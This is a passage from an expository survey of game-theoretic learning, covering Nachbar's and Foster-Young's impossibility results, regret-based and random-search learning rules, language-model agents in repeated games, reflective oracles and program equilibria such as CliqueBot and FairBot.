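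Nachbar's theorem shows that no reasonable list of strategies avoids the problem. Suppose each player has a set of strategies, which Nachbar calls "conventional", and a prior that would let her learn to predict any opponent who uses a conventional strategy. The set might contain all strategies that depend only on the last ten rounds, or all those that a finite computer program can carry out. Nachbar requires the sets to be neutral, meaning that they aren't chosen to fit a particular equilibrium. They can't depend on the payoffs, and they must treat both players and all actions alike. If a set contains a strategy, it also contains every version of that strategy that only relabels its output. If it contains a strategy that randomises, it also contains at least one non-random strategy that makes only moves the random one might have made.

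For any non-random strategy in Rowena's set, Colin's set must contain the strategy of working out what hers would do and showing the opposite side. If he used it, she would lose every round. But by assumption she would learn to predict him, and would then see that her strategy was going to keep losing. So her strategy can't have been a best response to her beliefs. A randomising strategy can't be one either, because it is optimal only if the non-random strategies it mixes between are optimal too, and her set contains at least one of those. Her best response therefore lies outside her set.

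Making the sets larger doesn't resolve the conflict. If Rowena can predict every opponent who uses the last ten rounds, her best response must use more than ten. If she can predict every finite program, her best response is not a finite program. If the sets contain every possible strategy, they include her best response, but no prior lets her predict them all. For any forecasting rule she uses, Colin has a strategy that shows tails whenever she thinks heads is more likely than not and heads otherwise, so her forecast is off by at least one half in every round. Some sets do contain their own best responses, such as the set available to agents with a shared reflective oracle, but using these sets takes more than an ordinary computer.

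The theorem covers sufficiently impatient players in any two-player game where neither player has a weakly dominant action. For matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some coordination games, it holds however patient the players are. It doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant in each round, so it doesn't conflict with the grim-trigger example.

The failure looks especially foolish in coordination games. Suppose Rowena and Colin both win if their coins match and both lose if they differ, and each again thinks the other either tosses a coin, always shows heads or always shows tails. If Rowena thinks Colin is more likely to always show heads than always show tails, and Colin thinks the reverse about her, she shows heads and he shows tails. In the second round, each copies the other's first move, so they mismatch again. Having seen the other show both heads and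 tails, each now believes the other is tossing a coin. Neither sees a reason to change, and they can go on mismatching forever. Nachbar's theorem shows that open-mindedness can't guarantee against such failures, though Nachbar doesn't argue that they are inevitable or even likely. A theory in which Bayesians always reach equilibrium therefore has to build some coordination into their priors.

### Small uncertainties about payoffs

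Nachbar's argument depends on which beliefs count as neutral. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Dean Foster and Peyton Young, 2001) allows the players any beliefs, any forecasting rule and any degree of patience. It assumes instead that neither player knows exactly what the other wants.

In their theorem, a small random amount is added to every payoff in matching pennies, or in any other two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all give every action positive probability. These amounts are drawn once, independently, from a continuous distribution over a narrow interval. Each player sees only their own payoffs, but both know the distribution. They then play the resulting game forever and see each other's actions.

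The argument is simplest if the players care only about the current round. If both were certain to make a particular move and both predicted well, one of them would foresee losing and switch. So at least one must intend to randomise, and a rational player randomises only if she expects exactly the same payoff from both actions. Suppose Rowena gets 1.003 for matching on heads, 0.998 for matching on tails and 0 otherwise. She is indifferent only if she thinks Colin will show heads with probability 0.998/2.001, or about 49.875%. If her forecast is higher or lower by even a millionth, she strictly prefers one side.

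Her forecast is very unlikely to equal that number. It can depend on the record of play and on what she knew at the start, but not on the small random amounts in her payoffs, which carry no information about Colin. After ten rounds there are about a million possible records, and at most that many possible forecasts. Even over the whole infinite game, the possible forecasts are countable, whereas her payoffs come from a continuous range, so the probability that her payoffs make her exactly indifferent at any of those forecasts is zero.

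Patient players are harder to analyse because they might use complicated conditional strategies that are predictable without randomising. Foster and Young show that if forecasts were good, neither player could expect to earn much more than the other over the rest of the game. A predictable player would give the other an easy profit, so each would have to randomise for many rounds in a row. Randomising again requires indifference, which Foster and Young show still has probability zero, although the equation is no longer linear.

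Foster and Young use "almost never" to mean that the probability of both players learning to predict is zero, counting both the draw of the payoffs and the course of play. A player learns to predict if the average squared difference between her forecasts and the probabilities her opponent intends to use approaches zero, so she can still make bad forecasts if they become rare enough. With probability one, at least one player fails this test, and play doesn't come close to any equilibrium of the repeated game in the same average sense. For other finite games, with normally distributed random amounts, Foster and Young show only that failure has a positive probability.

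By this measure, a forecast can be wrong about Colin even if it is right on average for players with his record. Suppose half of those players have payoffs that make them show heads, and the other half have payoffs that make them show tails. Rowena can then do no better than forecast a 50% chance of heads, but her forecast is off by one half because the probability that Colin shows heads is either 0 or 1. An outsider may see nothing unusual, since the overall frequencies of heads and tails can match the equilibrium.

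Young's later survey, *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, describes two ways to avoid the result. If the possible payoffs come from a finite or countable list, players can tailor their forecasts to that list. And if players optimise only approximately, they can randomise when they are nearly indifferent. Young thinks it is more realistic to assume that players don't know each other's payoffs than that they optimise exactly, because there is little evidence that people do the latter. Randomising between actions with almost equal payoffs loses a player very little, so the result shows more about exact rationality than about what sensible players could achieve.

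### Rules that ignore the other player's payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if it doesn't depend on the other players' payoffs, though it may use their past actions and the player's own payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) proves that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. The players in the paper's model adjust their mixed strategies smoothly over time and needn't be rational or hold beliefs.

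Suppose Rowena and Colin play matching pennies, and Rowena gradually adjusts her probability of heads, p, in response to Colin's, q. With her payoffs, she is indifferent when q is one half. For any p between 0 and 1, Colin's prizes for winning on heads and on tails could be such that he is indifferent at exactly that p. The only equilibrium would then be that p and a q of one half, so her rule must not move her away from it. But her rule can't depend on Colin's prizes, so it must leave p unchanged whenever q is one half, even if p is 0.6 and the actual equilibrium is at 0.5.

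The same is true of Colin's rule. Neither player's distance from equilibrium therefore directly pulls play back towards it, and after a small disturbance the pair tends to circle the equilibrium or drift away. The population of predictable players, randomisers and modellers circled its equilibrium in a similar way. Hart and Mas-Colell's result shows that no uncoupled rule works in every game, but some work in particular games. In fictitious play, for example, the average frequencies converge in matching pennies.

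### Settling for correlated equilibrium

Learners can do better by aiming for correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, known to all the players. If a mediator drew a combination from it and privately told each player their own action, no player could gain by disobeying while the others obeyed. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent.

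Correlated equilibria can be much better for the players than randomising separately. In the battle of the sexes game, two people want to go out together but prefer different events. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go separately, both get nothing. If a mediator tosses a coin and sends both to the same event, each gets 1.5 on average. In the equilibrium where they randomise independently, each gets two-thirds on average.

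In matching pennies a mediator can't help. Let HT be the probability that the mediator recommends heads to Rowena and tails to Colin, and so on. If Rowena is told heads, she should obey only if HH is at least HT, and if told tails only if TT is at least TH. Colin wants a mismatch, so he needs TH to be at least HH and HT to be at least TT. Together these conditions give

HH ≥ HT ≥ TT ≥ TH ≥ HH

so all four are equal, and the only correlated equilibrium is the one in which both players toss fair coins.

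Players can approach correlated equilibrium without predicting what anyone will do. A player's regret for an action is how much more she would have earned by choosing it in every past round, given what the others did. In the version of regret matching that Young describes, she chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their regrets. If no action has positive regret, she chooses at random. Suppose Rowena has won three rounds out of ten, and Colin has shown heads in six. She would have won six by always showing heads and four by always showing tails. Her regret is 3 for heads and 1 for tails, so she next shows heads with probability three-quarters.

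Her average regret per round can't stay above zero, whatever the others do. In matching pennies, either always showing heads or always showing tails would have won at least half the rounds, so in the long run she must win at least half herself. Nobody can therefore exploit her as Rowena exploited Colin in Nachbar's example.

When everyone uses this rule, the frequencies of the combinations of actions approach a set called the coarse correlated equilibria. These meet a weaker condition, in which nobody gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing the recommendation. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) uses a related rule, in which players leave their current action with probabilities that depend on how much they regret not having switched. Under that rule, the frequencies approach the correlated equilibria themselves. *A Reinforcement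 Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, also by Hart and Mas-Colell, obtains a similar result for players who know only their own actions and past payoffs, and who need not know that they have an opponent.

In matching pennies, both definitions allow only fair coin tosses, so each of the four combinations eventually comes up in about a quarter of rounds. But these guarantees cover only the record of play, so the players' intentions in any given round need not be in equilibrium. In games with many correlated equilibria, the frequencies may not settle on any one of them.

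### Searching at random

Other rules do bring the players' intentions close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds. Young describes one called hypothesis testing, which he and Foster had proposed in 2003:

1. Guess at random the probabilities with which the opponent chooses each action, and assume that they are fixed.
2. Play a smoothed best response to the guess, which usually picks the better action but sometimes picks another.
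3. Every so often, at random, begin a test that compares the guess with the opponent's actual frequencies over a long run of rounds.
4. Keep the guess if it is close enough, and otherwise make a new one.

The players get near an equilibrium by trying different guesses until both happen to hold ones that pass their tests, rather than by moving steadily towards it. Their behaviour then stays near the equilibrium for a long time. If the tests are long and strict enough, the players are at an ε-equilibrium in at least a fraction 1 − ε of all rounds. If they also lengthen and tighten the tests slowly enough, the probability that they are close to an equilibrium approaches one.

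Regret testing is a similar rule that doesn't use a model of the opponent. A player chooses her probabilities at random, keeps them for many rounds, and chooses again if she regrets not having played some fixed action. It gives the same guarantee in any finite two-player game.

The players do not optimise exactly, because they randomise even when one action is slightly better. They also do not settle permanently, since with fixed tests an unlucky sample will sometimes make a player abandon a good guess. The search may take a very long time. If both players in matching pennies choose their probabilities of heads at random, both land within 0.05 of one half only one time in a hundred, and the chance is much lower with more players and actions.

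These rules are uncoupled, but they avoid the 2003 impossibility result because they search at random instead of adjusting smoothly. According to Young, Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that no uncoupled rule based only on a fixed number of recent rounds makes behaviour converge to Nash equilibrium in every game. A player who uses hypothesis testing also remembers her current guess, which the recent rounds don't reveal. In games with a pure equilibrium, however, Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that random experimentation and a memory of two rounds are enough to reach one.

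### AI agents in repeated games

Language models seem unlikely to optimise exactly, since they usually choose their output partly at random. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to agents that draw one strategy at random from their beliefs about the opponent and then best-respond to it. Such an agent makes poor choices while it is unsure. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, its expected loss is at most the probability that two independent draws from its beliefs would differ. For an agent that considers only two strategies possible, this probability is 18% when it is 90% sure of one of them and about 2% when it is 99% sure.

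Kang proves that if all the agents use this method, play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The result requires each agent to choose from a finite menu of possible opponent strategies that includes the one the opponent is actually using. Every strategy on the menu must give each action at least some minimum probability, and the wrong strategies must keep making noticeably different predictions from the right one.

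These assumptions conflict if one action is clearly best. An agent that has become sure how its opponent plays will choose that action almost every time, so the probabilities of its other actions fall below the minimum. Making the agents choose at random now and then would solve this, but it would also limit how close they could get to equilibrium.

The theorem also excludes matching pennies. It applies only if at least one player can commit to a single action, let the other best-respond, and still get as much as she could guarantee by randomising. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who commits to defection gets 1, which is also the most she can guarantee. In matching pennies, a player who commits to either side gets 0 but could guarantee 0.5 by tossing a coin, and the same is true of her opponent. Kang takes this restriction from a 2022 paper by Thomas Norman, who showed that players can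 avoid Nachbar's conflict in games that meet this condition if they only have to predict what actually happens.

Kang also considers a simpler agent that predicts a single next move for its opponent and best-responds to it. If all the agents do this without randomising and their beliefs contain a grain of truth, their predictions eventually become correct, and they reach a pure equilibrium of the one-round game. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so two such agents cannot both have a grain of truth in that game.

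In the experiments, Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played against a copy of itself in five games, with 20 matches per game and 200 rounds per match. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes, a pricing game between two shops, a game between a helper and someone who may stop working if helped, and a game between a buyer and a seller who may supply poor goods. In one version, Kang counted how often play in rounds 161 to 180 matched any of the equilibria listed for the game. In another, Kang described a particular cooperative equilibrium in the prompt and told each agent to strongly expect the other to follow it.

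| Game | Any listed equilibrium: predict next move | Any listed equilibrium: sample and plan ahead | Cooperative equilibrium: predict next move | Cooperative equilibrium: sample and plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100% | 100% | 0% | 92.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 87.8% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Pricing | 100% | 100% | 0% | 94.8% |
| Helper and recipient | 100% | 97.2% | 0% | 93.3% |
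| Buyer and seller | 100% | 89.8% | 0% | 93.5% |

When the model chose its moves directly, without either method, it matched some equilibrium in at most 64.5% of these rounds and never followed the cooperative one. Kang then withheld the payoffs, so agents had to learn them from noisy rewards. The agents that planned ahead still followed the cooperative equilibrium in 71% to 98% of rounds, depending on the game.

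The first measure is lenient. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as success. The stricter cooperative test shows that planning ahead helps agents stay with an equilibrium that depends on future rewards and punishments. But both agents got their expectations from the prompt, so they began with the shared starting point that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes. Independently built agents would have to find that starting point themselves.

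## Agents that share a reflective oracle

Two Bayesian players can learn to predict each other if each one's list of possible strategies includes the strategy the other is using. But each player's strategy is a best response to her own list, and best responses tend to be more complex than anything on the list. Kalai and Lehrer's list of grim triggers is an exception, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that it stops being one when tit-for-tat is added. A player who is fairly sure that her opponent will always defect, but thinks he might be playing tit-for-tat, should defect in the first round and then cooperate if she saw him cooperate. That strategy is neither a grim trigger nor tit-for-tat, so it isn't on the list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of this work, *New paper* (2016), notes that adding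 the missing strategy only creates a new best response, which is also missing.

Leike and colleagues found a list of strategies that contains best responses to its own members and includes every strategy an ordinary computer program can carry out. The list relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a year earlier.

### Questions about the oracle's own answers

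Consider programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle. A question to the oracle names a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if it follows three rules:

- If the probability is above p, it always answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any fixed chance of a yes.

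Each answer is independent of the others, even when the question is repeated. The difficulty is that M may consult the same oracle, so the right answer can depend on the oracle's own answer.

Fallenstein and colleagues show how the third rule handles a self-defeating program. The program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. (By a standard result in computability theory, a program can contain its own description.) Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below ½, then 1 − x would be above ½ and the oracle would always have to answer yes, making x equal to 1. If x were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, making x equal to 0. The only consistent value is x = ½. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time,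 so the third rule allows the oracle to answer randomly.

The same reasoning works at other thresholds. If the program queries the oracle on whether its probability of outputting 1 is above 0.3, the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time, so that the program outputs 1 exactly 30% of the time. The oracle still gives definite answers to every other question about this program. For example, it always answers yes for a threshold of 0.29 and no for 0.31.

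Some programs never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may treat it as outputting 1 with any one probability from 0.3 to 0.5. Ten questions to the oracle are enough to find that number to within 0.001, because each question halves the range of possible values, which starts as 0 to 1. The oracle therefore gives every program output probabilities that sum to 1, even if the program sometimes runs forever. Because the oracle can choose these probabilities arbitrarily when a program might not finish, it need not reveal whether a program halts.

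Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow these rules for all programs at once. Their proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the Kakutani fixed-point theorem that Nash had used. The fixed point is a set of answers, one for each possible question, that remain correct when every program relies on them.

### Where the randomness comes from

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, numbered 1 and 0, whose expected payoffs U(1) and U(0) lie between 0 and 1. It needs a program that outputs 1 with probability

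[U(1) − U(0) + 1] / 2

which is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The program can do this by playing out the game once with each action, without working out the averages. The agent then queries the oracle about whether this probability is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because either action is a best response.

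Suppose Rowena and Colin both choose this way in matching pennies, where Rowena wants the coins to match. Let heads be action 1, and let r and c be the probabilities that Rowena and Colin show heads. Rowena expects c from heads and 1 − c from tails, so her formula gives c. Colin's gives 1 − r. So Rowena asks whether Colin will probably show heads, and Colin asks whether Rowena will probably show tails.

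If c were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes to Rowena, and she would always show heads. It would then always answer no to Colin, who would always show tails, so c would be 0. If c were below one half, the same steps would make c equal to 1. So c must be one half, and by the same argument, r must be too. Rowena's program has to run Colin's to play out the game, but this doesn't cause an infinite loop, because Colin's program consists of a single question to the oracle and so always finishes.

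All the randomness here comes from the oracle. Its answers are independent, so Colin can't learn which answer Rowena received by asking the same question.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that for every equilibrium of a game with rational-number payoffs, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. In Aumann and Brandenburger's coordination game, each player gets 2 if both choose one action, 1 if both choose the other, and 0 if their choices differ. With some oracles both players choose the better action, with others both choose the poorer one, and with the rest each chooses the better action with probability 1/3. The players' reasoning doesn't determine which of these outcomes occurs. In the prisoner's dilemma, they defect with any oracle, because each compares actions while holding the other's choice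 fixed.

### A class that contains its own best responses

That result covers a single game between players who know each other's programs. In 2016, Leike and colleagues extended the idea to players who learn over time, which requires each player to be uncertain about the other's strategy. Their paper stated without proof that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to these players. Nearly a decade later, Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the 2016 authors, gave a fuller construction and supplied the proof. The 2016 paper had also required the players to know that their opponents were Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary.

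The construction starts with all the strategies that a program can carry out with the oracle's help. Each program reads the record of play and outputs the next move, possibly at random. These programs can be listed, and the oracle fills in the missing probabilities for any that don't always output a move, so every program on the list defines a strategy. The list also includes every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out, because a program doesn't have to use the oracle.

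If Rowena's beliefs about Colin can be computed with the oracle, so can a best response to them. She can estimate what each action is worth as precisely as she likes, because distant rounds hardly matter. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, everything after the first 100 rounds makes up less than 0.003% of the total. But estimates alone can't settle a tie. If heads and tails both seem to be worth between 0.4999 and 0.5001, a more precise estimate may separate them, but if they are exactly equal she could go on calculating forever. So she asks the oracle which is better, as in the one-round game. It answers correctly if there is a difference and arbitrarily if there is none. With more than two actions, she compares each new action with the best so far.

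Rowena also needs a prior that covers the whole class. She can give each strategy π a positive weight w(π) and mix them:

ζ(record) = Σ_π w(π) × π(record)

Here π(record) is the probability that Colin would have made his recorded moves if he were using π, given Rowena's moves. The mixture ζ "dominates" the class, meaning ζ(record) is at least w(π) × π(record) for every π in the class. The mixture therefore gives positive probability to anything he might do.

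The mixture must itself be in the class, because otherwise Rowena's best response to it might not be. This is easy to ensure if the weights add up to 1 and can be calculated to any precision. But theorists often prefer to give shorter programs larger weights, and the usual weights of this kind can only be approximated from below and may add up to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues handle them with a program that contains its own description and uses the oracle to look up the probabilities it gave to earlier moves. The oracle then assigns any missing probability. The result may differ slightly from the intended mixture, but it still dominates the class.

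Each player's beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth. Rowena believes that Colin's strategy comes from ζ, so her best response is in the class. Colin's mixture covers the class, so it gives her actual strategy a positive weight. The same is true of his strategy and her mixture, so neither player has to be simpler than the other.

### When the players know the game

Wyeth and colleagues can now apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. If players repeat a known game, see one another's moves and best-respond to beliefs of this kind, their play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up showing heads and tails with nearly equal probability, as in the one-round equilibrium.

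They may take a long time to get there. If Colin's strategy takes 100 bits to write down, Rowena might start by giving it a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Under the bound on forecasting errors for Bayesian learners, her expected number of forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more is then at most about 3,500. This limit grows only in proportion to the number of bits, which is modest growth for a player who starts with almost no idea what her opponent is like.

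Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the oracle's class, because the class violates his condition that every randomising strategy must have a non-random counterpart in the class. For example, a strategy for matching pennies can query the oracle in round t about which side the t-th program on the list is likelier to show, and then show the other side. Every non-random strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list. If it is the 50th program, the new strategy is certain to differ from it in round 50, so no non-random strategy in the class can imitate the new one in every round.

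Foster and Young's theorem ruled out exact indifference by adding small random amounts to the payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues give two replies. First, their payoffs must be computable, so they can't include an arbitrary real number drawn from a continuous range. Second, the oracle is free to fill in the probabilities of programs that never halt, which gives it enough influence over the players' forecasts to make two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the mathematical objection, but it relies on the oracle to place Rowena's forecast precisely at her point of indifference, which no learning from Colin's moves would do.

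### When the players don't know the game

A player may also have to learn the rules, the payoffs and even whether anyone else is playing. Leike and colleagues treat everything outside the player, including the other players, as one unknown environment. They give her a prior over all environments that a program with the oracle could produce. This prior has a grain of truth, but Bayesian players can still fail to reach an equilibrium because they explore too little.

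In their example, Rowena and Colin are playing matching pennies without knowing it. Rowena repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and Colin always shows heads, so she wins two-thirds of the rounds and he wins one-third. Either of them could win every round by changing strategy. But suppose each starts with what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior, under which any departure from the current pattern will probably bring a payoff of 0 forever. If Rowena is patient and puts that risk above one in three, changing strategy isn't worthwhile for her, even if she would otherwise win every round. Colin has less to lose, so he would have to put the risk above two in three.

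Nothing Rowena and Colin see can change their minds. As long as Rowena keeps to her pattern, the real world looks the same as one in which departing from it would be disastrous, so the relative odds of the two never change. If Colin had known the game, he would have known that he could win half the rounds on average against anybody by tossing a coin, and he wouldn't have settled for a third.

Thompson sampling makes players explore more. A player draws one possible environment at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts as if it were the true one for a while before drawing again, instead of best-responding to all her beliefs at once. Eventually Rowena draws an environment in which always showing heads is best, tries it and finds that she wins. She has to keep each draw long enough to see most of its consequences. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, 44 rounds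 cover 99% of the future's total weight, and the theorem requires that share to approach 100% over time. Kang's language-model agents used the same idea in games whose rules they knew, planning against one strategy drawn from their beliefs.

Leike and colleagues prove that if all the players use Thompson sampling in this way, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1 for any ε above 0. This holds in every computable game, including games that never repeat. Wyeth and colleagues prove a version that requires the prior weights to add up to 1 and be computable to any precision, since otherwise a player might try to draw an environment and never get one.

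The guarantee is weaker than the one for known games in two ways. A player may still have bad spells, as long as they become rare. Her play is also judged only from her current position, so if an early experiment has permanently ruined her prospects, she still counts as succeeding when she makes the best of what remains. A cautious Bayesian might have avoided the experiment. But in a world with traps, a player who has to learn by trying can't be both safe and sure of finding the best strategy, so neither kind of player is clearly better there.

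### Approximating the oracle

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle's answers. If one could, a new program could calculate the probability that the oracle would answer yes to a question about the new program itself, and then do the opposite of the more likely answer. Because that probability is a fixed number, the new program would always produce the same output. The oracle would have to predict that output with certainty, but its more likely answer would be wrong. A program that only consults the oracle doesn't lead to this contradiction, because the oracle can answer at random.

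The answers can still be limit-computable. A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right value, even if the program never shows how close the current guess is. For example, to guess whether a program halts, we can run it and guess "no" until it stops, then switch to "yes". The guess is eventually right, but while it is "no" we can't tell whether it will change. By contrast, we can compute π to ten digits and know that they are correct.

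The first proof that reflective oracles exist did not show how to find one. Leike and colleagues constructed one with a search that goes through all possible questions in stages. At stage k, the search covers the first k questions, considers only probabilities of a yes that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and runs each program for k steps. It rejects any combination of answers that these runs show to be wrong. It then tries to extend a surviving combination to the next stage and backtracks if every extension fails. Each stage has finitely many combinations, so the search can return to it only finitely often, and the answer to each question eventually settles.

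The strategies in both convergence theorems are therefore also limit-computable. MIRI presented this as a promising route to approximation by anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and return their best answer so far. But the search is far too slow to be practical. At stage 10 there are already about 10³⁰ combinations of answers, most of which are irrelevant to the game. A player who stops early also has no bound on her error, and the theorems don't apply to her. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical.

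### Which oracle?

All these results assume that the players share one oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and in a game with several equilibria they can lead to different ones. Sharing an oracle therefore in effect fixes an equilibrium for every possible game before anyone plays. Suppose instead that in the coordination game Rowena uses an oracle that would lead both players to the better action if they shared it, while Colin uses one that would lead both to the poorer action. Rowena then chooses the better action and Colin the poorer one, each certain that the other will match, and both get nothing.

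Over many rounds, Rowena might learn to predict what Colin does. If his strategy is computable, she can learn it with any reflective oracle, because every oracle's class includes all the strategies that ordinary programs can carry out. But if his strategy depends on a different oracle from hers, it may fall outside her class, and her prior may then have no grain of truth. Two near-peers that best-respond to each other but have different origins face this problem.

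Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify. They suggest that it might suit people who share a culture, or parts of a single mind. The comparison with culture is reasonable, since people use conventions to know which of several equilibria to expect, but a convention covers only a few familiar situations, while the oracle covers all of them. The assumption is most natural when an agent predicts itself. Wyeth and colleagues use an oracle to build an agent that is unsure of its own future choices and whose beliefs about them contain a grain of truth.

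Computable substitutes would probably not remove the problem. Different designers could build different approximations, and nothing guarantees that agents using them would reach an equilibrium. A more realistic theory might have to explain how agents negotiate or otherwise agree on one.

It is also unclear how much a reflective oracle would help with anything besides other agents. Near-peers are too complex for an agent to simulate, but so are many things in the physical world, and we might expect a capable agent to handle all of them by the same general method. One candidate is to use incomplete models, which rule some things out without giving a probability to everything else. For example, Rowena might notice that Colin never shows the same side three times running, and use that without having any view about his other moves. Agents with incomplete models don't have to predict an equal completely,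 but nobody has yet shown that they would reach equilibrium as reliably as agents that share an oracle.

### An oracle for one shared prediction

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes an alternative oracle called the reflective universal inductor. The paper's agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so each possible world in their priors includes the agent itself. Both kinds of oracle can support such agents. A reflective oracle answers questions about any program, while the reflective universal inductor answers questions about a single prediction, a weighted mixture of all the programs that may consult the inductor. Each question is whether, given the record so far, the mixture assigns a particular next symbol a probability above p. Because the mixture includes programs that use its own predictions, showing that the inductor exists again requires a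 proof that a consistent set of answers exists.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a question | Any one program | A mixture of all programs |
| Chance that a program never halts | Assigned arbitrarily to the possible outputs | Left out of the mixture |
| Agents' priors | Can differ | Must be the same |
| Questions a program can ask | No limit | A limit for each symbol of output, set before the first question |
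| Planning | Can cover the whole future | Approximate, over a limited number of steps |

The second row shows the new oracle's main advantage. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, a reflective oracle can add the remaining 0.2 to either output, which affects every mixture that includes the program. The new oracle counts only the 0.3 and the 0.5, so its predictions depend only on what programs actually output. The new oracle also resembles current AI systems more closely, since a language model likewise uses one learned predictor for its own words and everyone else's.

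Because of the limit on questions, agents can't calculate exact best responses, but they can plan further ahead and more accurately as time passes. The paper proves that such agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is nearly the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to the others'. Agents that always plan the same number of steps ahead can fail to reach one. The proof that they can fail uses the same kind of dogmatic belief that kept Rowena and Colin from exploring.

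The inductor makes sharing harder in one respect, because the agents must have the same prior as well as the same oracle. Fixing the prior may not determine the oracle, since the paper leaves open whether several inductors can fit the same prior.

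## Programs that read each other's code

Agents that share a reflective oracle still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because each treats the other's choice as fixed. That changes if one agent's action can depend on how the other makes its choice. Suppose Rowena and Colin play the dilemma once, but they simultaneously submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". As before, the players get 3 each if both programs cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one program defects, its player gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

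A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player could get more by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of this game, since neither player can get more than 1 against a program that always defects, but it is no longer the only one.

### Cooperating only with a copy

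The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Theorists call it CliqueBot, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to a 1984 paper by McAfee. If Rowena and Colin both submit CliqueBot, they get 3 each. If Rowena submits anything else, Colin's program defects and she gets at most 1, so the equilibrium is strict. CliqueBot avoids the endless loop of simulations because it compares the two texts without running either.

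But "anything else" includes programs that do the same thing. If Rowena adds a comment to her code or writes it in another programming language, both programs defect. Two players who thought of CliqueBot independently would almost certainly get 1 each. So the equilibrium resists deviation very well, but players can hardly reach it without agreeing on the exact text beforehand. They could give their programs a list of acceptable opponents, but somebody has to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

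Programs that recognise an exact text can sustain much more than cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a result of the kind that game theorists call a folk theorem. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a program equilibrium can give the players a set of payoffs if and only if two conditions hold:

- The players could get these payoffs on average by choosing mixed strategies independently.
- Each player gets at least her minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can.

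To avoid problems with halting, the theorem restricts which programs the players can submit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1. Suppose that when the two programs recognise each other's text, Rowena's always cooperates and Colin's defects half the time. She gets 1.5 on average and he gets 4. This is an equilibrium too, because either player would get at most 1 by switching programs. The folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but gives little reason to expect it. In matching pennies, the theorem adds nothing, because each player can still guarantee 0.5 by submitting a program that tosses a coin.

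### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Arithmetic is enough because numbers can encode programs and proofs. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can score more than 3 against it.

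Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is much less obvious. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so neither seems able to go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

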